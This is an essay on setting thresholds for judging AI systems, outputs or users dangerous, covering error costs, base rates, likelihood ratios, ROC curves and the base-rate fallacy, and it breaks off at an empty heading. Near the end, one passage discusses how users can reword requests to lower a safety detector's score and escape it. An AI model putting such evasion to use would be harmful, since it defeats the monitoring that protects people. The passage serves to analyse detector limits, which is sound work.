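# Optimal thresholds for judging an AI system dangerous: base rates, likelihood ratios and error costs

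## The decision, its two errors and the basic terms

A danger threshold is the amount of evidence at which someone starts to treat an AI system, one of its outputs or one of its users as dangerous. They might then block a reply, close an account, call the police or keep a model off the market. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so a threshold low enough to catch most dangerous cases will also catch some safe ones, and raising it to spare those will let more dangerous cases through. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the best threshold depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of error does.

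Two decisions show the range of the problem. In the first, a company screens a million conversations a day for dangerous use of its chatbot. That is a modest number, since OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). According to Gizmodo, OpenAI first uses software to flag conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others. Human reviewers then read them and can report a user to the police if they judge the threat imminent. People also mention violence harmlessly when they discuss fiction, history, politics or their own lives, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes, and the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish such talk from the dangerous kind.

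In the second decision, a developer has trained one new model and must decide whether it is too dangerous to release. The developer may have a great deal of evidence, but all of it is about that one model.

Doctors, airport inspectors and tax auditors face the same kind of choice. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, listed more than a dozen such yes-or-no diagnoses, from whether a suitcase holds explosives to whether a tax return justifies an audit, and suggested that one general process underlies them all. In philosophy, Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, take a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner as the classic statement of the problem. Rudner argued that the certainty we should demand of a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. He wanted stronger evidence that a drug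 is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. His argument does not determine how much stronger the evidence should be, which requires writing down how bad each error would be.

### Four outcomes and their costs

The case is either dangerous or safe, and the decision-maker either raises an alarm or lets it pass. An alarm here means treating the case as dangerous, whatever action that involves. (Sending the case to human review is a third option with a cost of its own, which the basic table leaves out.) Each of the four combinations has a cost:

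| | Alarm: treat as dangerous | Pass: treat as safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is dangerous** | Correct alarm, cost A | Miss, cost M |
| **The case is safe** | False alarm, cost F | Correct pass, cost S |

A miss in the screening decision might be a user who gets help planning an attack and carries it out. A false alarm might be a novelist who loses an account or is questioned by the police about a fictional plot. For the developer, a miss is the harm a released model does, and a false alarm is the income and public benefit lost by not releasing a harmless model.

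Suppose that after all the evidence the probability of danger is p. An alarm then has an expected cost of pA + (1−p)F, and a pass has an expected cost of pM + (1−p)S. Subtracting the first from the second gives

p(M − A) − (1−p)(F − S),

and the alarm is the cheaper choice when this is positive. M and A appear only as a difference, and so do F and S. The reason is that the decision-maker chooses the column of the table and never the row, so any cost that comes with the row regardless drops out. The developer has already paid to train the model, for instance, and that money is gone in all four cells.

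Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that for the purpose of deciding, the four costs come down to a single number. Adding the same amount to every cell changes no decision, and neither does multiplying every cell by a positive number, so it makes no difference whether the costs are in dollars or cents. A convenient form of that single number is the cost ratio:

L = (M − A) / (F − S).

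L is how much more a miss costs than a correct alarm, divided by how much more a false alarm costs than a correct pass. Elkan requires both differences to be positive, so that the wrong choice costs more than the right one whether or not the system is dangerous. If only one difference is positive, the same choice is best whatever the evidence, so there is no threshold to set.

People who skip the subtraction can get L badly wrong. Kaivanto and Steel reproduce a 1991 estimate of the costs of diagnosing lead poisoning: $4,361 for a correct diagnosis of a poisoned patient, $6,159 for a missed one, $168 for a false alarm and $63 for a correct all-clear. The differences are $1,798 and $105, so L is about 17. Dividing $6,159 by $168 would instead give about 37, more than twice the correct value. Most of the discrepancy arises because even a correctly diagnosed patient needs treatment, which costs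 money, and still incurs $2,898 of indirect losses. Kaivanto and Steel point out that little may be lost by failing to diagnose a terrible disease if it has no effective treatment. M − A is then small however large M is. The same applies to a developer who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month. M − A includes only the harm that holding back would avert, which may be a small part of the total.

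Elkan also warns against measuring the costs in different cells from different baselines. The cost table published with a set of German loan records listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged in both cases. This error misstates the bank's accounts but doesn't change its decisions, because the gap between refusing and accepting a good customer is still 1. Counting the same money twice is worse. A developer who enters lost revenue as a cost of shelving a safe model, and then enters the same revenue as a gain from releasing it, doubles that part of F − S. If revenue is all that is at stake there, L comes out at half its proper value.

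This arithmetic does not determine whose costs count. For tuberculosis, Kaivanto and Steel cite a 1971 figure that amounts to L = 400 (medical writers usually quote the inverse, 1/400). Lusted derived it by asking physicians how much they valued correct and incorrect diagnoses, including the effects on their own self-esteem and reputation with colleagues as well as the value to the patient and to society. A company that screens its users could likewise count bad headlines as a cost, and the threshold would then be optimal for the company but not necessarily for the public.

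### Base rates, odds and the strength of evidence

The decision depends on the error costs and on the probability that the system is dangerous. That probability combines what one knew before looking at the case with the evidence the case adds.

The base rate, π, is the share of cases that are dangerous. For a one-off case, it is the probability of danger assigned before seeing the evidence, usually called the prior. Kaivanto and Steel observe that philosophers in Rudner's tradition have given the base rate very little attention, since they tend to discuss only the chances of the two errors. Odds are often easier to work with than probabilities. They are the probability of one state divided by the probability of the other, so the odds of danger are π/(1−π). If π is 10%, the odds of danger are 1 to 9 and the odds of safety are 9 to 1.

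The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the case is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is safe. A ratio above 1 favours danger, a ratio below 1 favours safety, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help tell the two apart. A question about how a certain poison works might sound sinister, but if toxicology students and crime writers are as likely to ask it as poisoners are, its likelihood ratio is 1.

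Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. The detector's performance is then described by its hit rate, the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases it flags. Swets and colleagues show how the two rates move together using a stylised example of a doctor who tests for glaucoma by measuring eye pressure. Healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some patients. Lowering the cut-off to 20 finds more of them but also misdiagnoses more healthy people. If the quality of the test is fixed, moving the cut-off can't improve one rate without worsening the other.

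Their second illustration is breast cancer screening. A stricter threshold might find 80 of every 100 cancers while falsely flagging 20 of every 100 healthy women. A more lenient one might find 95 and falsely flag 50. Which threshold is better depends on the costs of the two errors and on how many of the women have cancer, and neither rate contains that information.

If one knows only that the alarm went off, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This is 0.80/0.20 = 4 at the stricter threshold and 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 at the lenient one, so an alarm at the lenient threshold is weaker evidence. Someone who sees the score itself can weigh the evidence more precisely, because each score has its own likelihood ratio. In the glaucoma example, a reading of 45 never comes from a healthy eye, while a reading of 31 easily might, and the alarm alone does not distinguish the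 two.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. In the form that uses odds, it reads:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of danger given the evidence is the probability of the evidence given danger, times π, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability of safety given the evidence has the same form and the same divisor, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels the divisor.

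Suppose a developer gives a 10% probability to a new model being dangerous, and a test with the stricter of the two pairs of rates above raises an alarm. The odds of danger were 1 to 9. Multiplied by 4 they become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The alarm has tripled the probability, and the model is still more likely safe than dangerous. Whether 31% is enough to hold it back is a question about L. (The optimal rule is to raise the alarm once the likelihood ratio reaches (1−π)/(πL).)

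Keeping the prior separate from the evidence guards against a common misreading of detector scores. Because dangerous examples are rare in practice, engineers often train a detector on a collection in which half the examples are dangerous. When such a detector gives a case an 80% probability of being dangerous, that figure is correct if half of all cases are dangerous. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, so the output odds of 4 to 1 equal the likelihood ratio. Where the base rate is 10%, the correct probability for the same case is again 31%. Elkan proved the general formula for moving from one base rate to another. The formula assumes that only the mix of dangerous and safe cases has changed and that dangerous cases look the same as they did in training, which is no longer true once users learn to disguise their requests.

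### A frequency and a degree of belief

Bayes' rule takes any number between 0 and 1 as its prior. In the two decisions, though, the number means different things.

In the screening decision, π is a frequency, the share of conversations that are dangerous. The company can estimate it by drawing conversations at random, having careful readers judge each one, and dividing the number judged dangerous by the total. This takes a lot of work when danger is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none. The readers will also make mistakes. Kaivanto and Steel note that medical researchers can sometimes settle who had a disease by dissection after death, but there is no equivalent test for a chat log. These are difficulties of measurement, since a definite number of yesterday's million conversations were dangerous and more work brings the company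 closer to that number.

Published tallies of alarms do not give the base rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, between January and June 2026. These are the cases the company found and reported. To calculate a base rate, one would have to remove any false alarms, add the cases it missed and divide by everything it screened. The company also made over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline to measure them by.

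Even a well-measured frequency applies only to a particular population. The tuberculosis rates that Kaivanto and Steel use are 0.05% for the United States and 0.87% for Lusaka province in Zambia, a seventeenfold difference. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the population the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with a man's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The company has a version of this problem, since new accounts may be riskier than old ones, but it can measure the frequency within each group.

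The developer has nothing comparable to count. There is one new model, and it is either dangerous or not. If probability were the frequency in the cases at hand, the probability that the model is dangerous would have to be 0 or 1, just as the frequency of heads in a single coin toss must be 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who strictly equated probability with frequency, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. The developer could count how many of its earlier models were dangerous, but the new model is a worry mainly because of how it differs from them.

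The remaining option is to read the prior as a degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they consider fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A developer with a prior of 10% would think ten cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the model is dangerous. One of the definition's known weaknesses is especially awkward here, because a bettor may no longer value the winnings once the event has happened. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been useless to him.

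Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability, because someone whose beliefs break them would accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But two experts can obey these laws and still disagree widely, with one giving a new model a 1% chance of being dangerous and the other 30%. If both then see the same alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 4, the first moves to about 4% and the second to 63%. They agree about the evidence but may still disagree about whether to release the model, so disputed priors need separate treatment.

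Over time, the company can check its base rate more easily than the developer can. If the company assumed ten dangerous conversations a day and careful sampling repeatedly gives an estimate of a hundred, it knows that its base rate was wrong and by how much. A developer who released a model after giving it a 10% chance of being dangerous eventually learns at most whether it was dangerous, and either outcome is compatible with 10%.

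## Deriving the threshold that minimises expected cost

An alarm is cheaper than a pass, as the comparison of their expected costs showed, when the probability of danger after the evidence, p, satisfies

p(M − A) > (1−p)(F − S).

Dividing both sides by (1−p)(M − A) leaves the odds of danger on the left and 1/L on the right:

p/(1−p) > 1/L.

The decision-maker should therefore raise the alarm when the odds of danger exceed 1 to L. Solving for p turns this into a probability threshold:

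alarm if p > p* = 1/(1 + L).

When L is 9 the threshold is 10%, and when the two errors are equally costly it is 50%.

Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form for someone who wants to know how strong the evidence must be. Replacing p/(1−p) with the prior odds of danger times the likelihood ratio, and moving the prior odds to the right-hand side, gives

alarm if likelihood ratio > β = (1−π)/(πL).

So β is the prior odds of safety divided by the cost ratio, L. For the developer with a 10% prior, β is 9/L, so the test alarm, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, is enough to judge the system dangerous if L is above 2.25. The probability form gives the same cutoff, because the alarm raised the probability of danger to 4/13, which equals 1/(1 + 2.25).

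In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives both forms for an observer who must say whether a faint signal is present. In his example, a person on a foggy night thinks someone may be approaching. The slightest hint should convince them if a friend is due to arrive, but they should need much stronger evidence on a rarely travelled road. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to a developer whose tests of a new model have found nothing wrong. The paper assumes even prior odds and that an unsafe release costs a hundred times as much as an unnecessary delay. β is then 0.01, so the developer may release the model only if the clean result was at least a hundred times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

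The rule works on one case at a time, but it also gives the lowest average cost over a million cases. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the choice made for one piece of evidence places no constraint on the choice for another, so the average is lowest when each choice is the cheapest for its own evidence. (This fails if cases compete for something scarce, such as the time of human reviewers.)

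### Why the base rate appears in only one form

Bayes' rule uses the base rate to calculate the probability after the evidence, so using the base rate again in the threshold for that probability would count it twice. The likelihood ratio describes only the evidence, so its threshold, β, has to include the base rate.

Suppose the screening company sets L at 10. Its probability threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, for every account. If 1% of conversations from new accounts are dangerous and 0.1% of conversations from old accounts are, β is 9.9 for new accounts and 99.9 for old ones. Evidence against an old account therefore needs a likelihood ratio about ten times as high to reach the same 9% threshold.

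Confusing the two forms can cause many false alarms. A detector trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples gives a score of 9% when the likelihood ratio is 0.1, which is evidence of safety. If the company applied its 9% threshold to those scores, it would flag new accounts at a likelihood ratio 99 times lower than the rule requires. The correct cut-off for that detector's scores is about 91%.

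The same threshold can also look strict as a likelihood ratio and lax as a probability. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, one case in a million contains a signal, a false alarm costs 100 and a correct alarm earns 1,000,000. L is 10,000 and β is about 100, so an alarm requires evidence about a hundred times more probable with a signal than without one. The probability of a signal at that threshold is only about 0.01%.

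Classification software often returns the more probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and minimises expected cost only when L is 1. Someone who can't change that threshold could change the mix of training data instead. Elkan proved that, for a fixed threshold of 50%, the number of safe examples should be multiplied by 1/L. But he also argued that rebalancing the data has little effect on the classifiers that standard learning methods produce, which is a reason to move the threshold instead.

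### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

The derivation needs a prior and a cost ratio, and a decision-maker may have neither. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found a way to design a test without them. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to learn whether any single hypothesis is true. They fixed the false-alarm rate at a tolerable level and asked which rule would then have the lowest miss rate.

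The Neyman–Pearson lemma again gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Of all the rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the highest hit rate raises the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant k, with k set to produce that false-alarm rate.

The proof treats a rule as a list of the observations that trigger an alarm. Adding an observation to the list raises the false-alarm rate by its probability if the case is safe, and raises the hit rate by its probability if the case is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore the increase in hit rate per unit of false-alarm rate. Suppose a list contains every observation with a ratio above k. Any other list with the same false-alarm rate must drop some of these observations and add others in their place. The dropped observations contributed more than k per unit and the added ones contribute at most k, so the other list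 has a lower hit rate.

Neyman and Pearson gave an example in which a plausible test performs worse than the best one. Five measurements are drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known average, and the aim is to detect whether the spread is greater than supposed, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio leads to a test based on deviations from the known average. They suspected that many people had used deviations from the sample's own average instead. If the true spread is double the supposed one, the likelihood ratio test misses the increase 42% of the time and the test using the sample average misses it 49% of the time. If the true spread is triple, the figures are 11% and 17%.

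The lemma does not determine which false-alarm rate to accept. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a conviction should require. They thought the answer depended on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are to the community. They wrote that the balance between the errors "must be left to the investigator". An investigator who chooses a false-alarm rate for such reasons is weighing the costs of the errors without stating them.

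### Why different criteria lead to the same test

Two decades later, engineers faced the same problem with radio receivers. An observer sees a voltage that varies over time and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Neyman and Pearson defined the best observer as the one with the highest hit rate for a given false-alarm rate, Siegert as the one that made the fewest errors in total, and Woodward and Davies as the one that computed the probability of a signal given the evidence. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, showed that one receiver satisfies all of these definitions. It calculates the likelihood ratio of the incoming voltage, and the observer answers yes when the ratio passes a chosen level. The level depends on the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors.

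Fox had a short proof, which Tanner, in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, reproduces. Let W be the weight one puts on the false-alarm rate relative to the hit rate, and choose the list of alarm-triggering observations that makes

hit rate − W × false-alarm rate

as large as possible. Both rates are sums over the same list, so one can combine them term by term. An observation x on the list contributes

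P(x if dangerous) − W × P(x if safe).

The total is greatest when the list includes every x for which this is positive and none for which it is negative. An observation therefore belongs on the list when its likelihood ratio is at least W. (For continuous measurements, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.)

Expected cost fits this pattern. The average cost per case of using a rule is

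πM + (1−π)S − π(M − A) × hit rate + (1−π)(F − S) × false-alarm rate.

The first two terms don't depend on the threshold. Dividing the rest by π(M − A) shows that minimising cost is the same as maximising the hit rate minus β times the false-alarm rate, so W is β. Someone who only wants the fewest errors sets L to 1, which gives W = (1−π)/π. Under Neyman and Pearson's criterion, W is the k at which the false-alarm rate reaches its allowed maximum. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) concludes that priors and costs change the constant in the test but never its form.

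As a result, people who disagree about base rates or costs can use the same detector with different cut-offs. Any detector score that ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio allows the same decisions, provided someone works out which score corresponds to β.

### The best point on the ROC curve

Each cut-off on a detector's score gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is so high that no case triggers an alarm, and rises to the top right, where every case does. A useless detector follows the diagonal, because it flags dangerous and safe cases at the same rate.

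The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at that cut-off. Lowering the cut-off slightly flags a few more cases. The hit rate rises by the fraction of all dangerous cases that are newly flagged, and the false-alarm rate rises by the fraction of all safe cases that are newly flagged. The slope is the first fraction divided by the second. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, uses this to give a geometric argument for the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In this argument, the highest possible curve has its steepest segments first, which means flagging the observations with the largest likelihood ratios first.

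Lowering the cut-off reduces expected cost as long as each extra unit of false-alarm rate brings more than β units of hit rate, which is the case while the curve is steeper than β. Once the curve is flatter than β, lowering the cut-off further raises expected cost, so the optimum is where the slope equals β. Kaivanto and Steel describe the same point geometrically. All combinations of the two rates with the same expected cost lie on a straight line of slope β, and the lowest-cost line that still reaches the curve touches it at the optimum.

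In the breast-screening example, moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one raises the hit rate by 15 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 30, a slope of 0.5. The lenient threshold is therefore better only when β is below 0.5. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, β is 99/L, so the lenient threshold is better only if L exceeds 198.

The choice between the thresholds affects only the additional women whom the lenient one flags, and their likelihood ratio is 0.5. The lenient threshold is therefore better than the strict one only when β is below 0.5. The likelihood ratio for all alarms at the lenient threshold is 1.9, but that average includes the women whom the strict threshold would also flag. Comparing β with 1.9 would therefore wrongly favour the lenient threshold when β is between 0.5 and 1.9.

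People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. But the area is a poor guide to a particular decision. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows two curves with equal areas where, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, one detector catches 80% of the positive cases and the other catches 50%.

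### A formula for normally distributed scores

When the scores of safe and dangerous cases both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off has a simple formula. Measure scores so that safe cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous cases then average d′, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the likelihood ratio at score x:

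exp(d′x − d′²/2).

Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the cut-off:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two averages, which is the right cut-off when β is 1. The remaining term raises the cut-off when β is greater than 1 and lowers it when β is less than 1.

Kaivanto and Steel work through a medical example in which 10% of patients have a disease and d′ is 1. A correct diagnosis costs 2, a missed one 10, a false alarm 1.78 and a correct all-clear 0. They suggest that such costs would make sense for a disease that is severe if untreated, with a very effective treatment that starts immediately on diagnosis. A healthy patient who tests positive then goes through nearly everything a sick one does. The calculation runs:

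β = (0.9/0.1) × (1.78 − 0)/(10 − 2) = 9 × 0.2225 = 2.00.

The cut-off is 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19. Scores exceed it in 11.6% of healthy patients and 42.3% of sick patients. L is about 4.5, so the doctor should diagnose the disease once its probability passes 18%.

A hit rate of 42% may look like a failure when a miss is the most expensive outcome, but with a detector this weak the alternatives cost more. The table uses their figures to compare the average cost per patient at several cut-offs:

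| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.80 |
| 0.50 (midpoint) | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.94 |
| 1.19 (optimum) | 11.6% | 42.3% | 0.85 |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 26.0% | 0.87 |
| Diagnose no one | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Moving from the optimum to a 5% false-alarm rate raises the expected cost by only about 3%. Near the optimum, the curve is almost parallel to the equal-cost line, so a modest error in the threshold adds little to the expected cost.

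Because β is a ratio, its logarithm is the log of the odds of safety minus the log of L. Landy points out that priors and payoffs therefore have additive effects on the cut-off. Making misses ten times as costly lowers x* by 2.3/d′. If danger is already rare, making it ten times rarer raises x* by nearly the same amount. He describes airport baggage screeners as caught between these effects, because bombs are very rare, which calls for a high cut-off, but missing one is disastrous, which calls for a low one.

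Kaivanto and Steel argue that base rates influence the threshold much more than costs do, and that changes in cost stop mattering when the base rate is small enough. But by their own formula, a tenfold change in L moves the cut-off by 2.3/d′ however rare the disease is. Their claim makes more sense as a claim about error rates. When the cut-off is far out in the tail, hardly any cases reach it, so moving it barely changes either error rate. Those small changes can still matter if a miss is catastrophic.

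They also show that a better detector does not always mean fewer errors of both kinds. With β held at 2, the formula gives these optimal rates:

| d′ | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 89.8% |

A very weak detector should almost never trigger an alarm, because its evidence rarely reaches β. As the detector improves, acting on its evidence is worthwhile more often, so false alarms at first increase. A company that sees more false alarms after upgrading its detector has therefore not necessarily set the new threshold badly.

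### Working back from a threshold to its implied costs

The rule also works in reverse. Given a threshold that someone has already chosen, one can calculate the cost ratio that would make it optimal. For a probability threshold this takes one step:

L = (1 − p*)/p*.

A company that closes accounts only when the probability of danger exceeds 90% is acting as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss. If it says a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold should be about 1%.

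For a cut-off on a score or an error rate, the calculation also needs the base rate and the quality of the detector. Kaivanto and Steel apply it to the 0.05 significance level, the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5% false-alarm rate, where a false alarm means announcing an effect that does not exist. If d′ is 2, the slope of the ROC curve at that point is 3.63, so 0.05 is optimal only when the odds against the hypothesis, divided by L, equal 3.63. If d′ is 0.2, that ratio must equal 1.36.

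The same 0.05 convention therefore implies very different relative error costs in different fields. With d′ at 2 and half of all tested hypotheses true, it minimises expected cost if a false alarm is 3.63 times as costly as a miss. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is true, the odds against a tested hypothesis are 99 to 1, and the convention minimises expected cost if a miss is about 27 times as costly as a false alarm.

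Kaivanto and Steel use this to examine two common positions on the convention. One, which they associate with the philosopher Karl Popper, is that most hypotheses are false and science should above all avoid false positives. Suppose the odds against a hypothesis are 6 to 1 and a false alarm is twice as costly as a miss. β is then 12, far above 3.63, so 0.05 is too lenient. With d′ at 2, the best false-alarm rate would be about 1.2%.

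Other philosophers have argued that 0.05 is too strict where misses are much worse than false alarms, as they may be when testing whether a chemical is toxic. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument also needs a base rate. Even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, 0.05 is optimal when the odds against the hypothesis are about 36 to 1, and at longer odds the threshold should be stricter. The lead-poisoning figures, by contrast, support a looser threshold. With 12% of children poisoned and L at about 17, β is 0.43, so a doctor should diagnose poisoning even on evidence that mildly favours health. The best false-alarm rate in this case approaches 5% only when the test is almost perfect.

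An implied cost ratio isn't evidence of anyone's motives, since scientists may use 0.05 out of habit. Kaivanto and Steel say only that certain values would justify the choice. They do think the method can show whose interests a threshold serves, because a patient, a clinic and an insurer would each assign different costs to the outcomes. But the implied ratio depends heavily on the assumed base rate. A critic who believes danger is ten times rarer than a company believes will infer a cost ratio about ten times higher from the same alarms.

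### What the derivation assumes

Computing the likelihood ratio requires the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous and its probability if the system is safe. These probabilities can be hard to write down. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of a probability density over all images of cats. In practice, engineers train a detector on labelled examples and hope that its scores rank cases in roughly the same order as the likelihood ratio would.

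Danger comes in many forms, and Neyman and Pearson recognised that the best test against one alternative may not be the best against another. If an average might be either higher or lower than supposed, for example, no single test is best against both possibilities. The words that indicate a planned poisoning are similarly of little use for detecting a stalker. One can average over the kinds of danger, but this requires a prior for each kind, and the resulting test will be a compromise.

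The costs must also be known, at least on average. If M is uncertain, its expected value can replace it, because each action's expected cost is linear in M. Minimising expected cost treats a certain loss of 10 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, so someone especially averse to large losses would need a different objective or would have to build that aversion into M.

The probability form requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of cases given a 10% probability of danger should be dangerous. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) shows the effect of poor calibration in an example of screening for osteoarthritis, where L is 2 and the threshold is therefore one third. Using this threshold instead of 50% cuts the expected cost by 17.4%, and the whole saving comes from a group of patients whose true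 probability of disease is 40%. An overconfident model, which pushes probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, gives that group a probability of 23%. This is below the threshold, so the doctor passes them over and the saving disappears.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested programs that read a text and a question and return a probability for each possible answer. They set a cut-off on English data so that one commercial model, Jev, would be right in 95% of the cases it decided alone. The same cut-off met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing errors were enough to make a cut-off set on clean text miss its target. Brom and Weigang also found poor calibration in the tail of the probability range, where an extreme cost ratio puts the threshold. If L is 10,000, the decision depends on whether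 a probability is above or below 0.01%, and few datasets have enough cases to check calibration at that level.

Finally, the derivation assumes that moving the threshold does not change the evidence. That is true of weather and tumours, but a user who wants help with a crime can reword a request until it gets through. Brom and Weigang found that a single typo could change even a decision with a probability of 0.9999. Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2 and its cut-off is set for a β of 2, so that it catches 74% of dangerous users. If those users learn to lower their scores by one standard deviation, it will catch 36%. Its false-alarm rate will still be 9%, so checks on safe users alone would not reveal the change.

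## Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose the company that screens a million conversations a day has a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. The detector flags 90 of the day's 100 dangerous conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe ones, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

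The share of alarms that are correct is the detector's precision. Written with rates instead of counts, it is

precision = π × hit rate / [π × hit rate + (1−π) × false-alarm rate].

This calculation applies Bayes' rule for someone who knows only that the alarm went off. The odds form is quicker, because it only requires multiplying the prior odds of danger, 1 to 9,999, by the alarm's likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.01 = 90. The result is 90 to 9,999, or about 111 false alarms for every correct one.

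Catching every dangerous conversation would add only ten correct alarms and raise precision to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 safe conversations. When danger is rare, high precision requires a false-alarm rate well below the base rate.

Precision therefore depends on where someone uses a detector as well as on how good it is. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a program that looks for economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures for sudden price moves. Official calendars show which of its finds are real. The program searched three sets of dates:

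| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs reports) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who had tried the program only on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third, five times the true figure. The precision formula gives 17.7%. The perfect record on Federal Reserve dates was not evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because every date in that set had a real announcement, which made false alarms impossible.

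The program's false-alarm rate was 36%, although its threshold sounds strict. It accepted any two-minute price move larger than ten standard deviations of the one-second changes. But random drift accumulates, and over 120 seconds its standard deviation is √120, or about 11, times the one-second figure, so the threshold was less than one standard deviation of the two-minute drift. In a simulation where 2% of the candidates were real, Huang and colleagues compared this rule with one that required three standard deviations of the two-minute drift. The second rule reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.27% and raised precision from 5% to 88%.

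### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging the probability of danger after an alarm from the detector's accuracy alone. In its best-known form, people mistake the hit rate (the probability of an alarm given danger) for the precision (the probability of danger given an alarm). The two are equal only when the detector flags as many cases as there are dangerous ones. The company's detector flags about 1% of conversations, but only 0.01% of all conversations are dangerous, so its precision is about a hundredth of its hit rate.

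Huang and colleagues credit a 1980 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel with naming the error. Psychologists had described it earlier. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, observed their colleagues making it about diagnostic signs, as *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) recounts. (Later experiments tested how often people ignore base rates.)

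People can similarly mistake the false-alarm rate for the chance that an alarm is false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 91% chance of being healthy, because among 1,000 people there will be one correct positive and about ten false ones. A patient who made the mistake would put that chance at 1%.

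The same article reports that police in Cardiff used facial recognition at a football final in 2017. The software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible persons of interest, but 2,297 of these were false matches. Its precision was therefore 7%, even though it wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

### The opposite mistake

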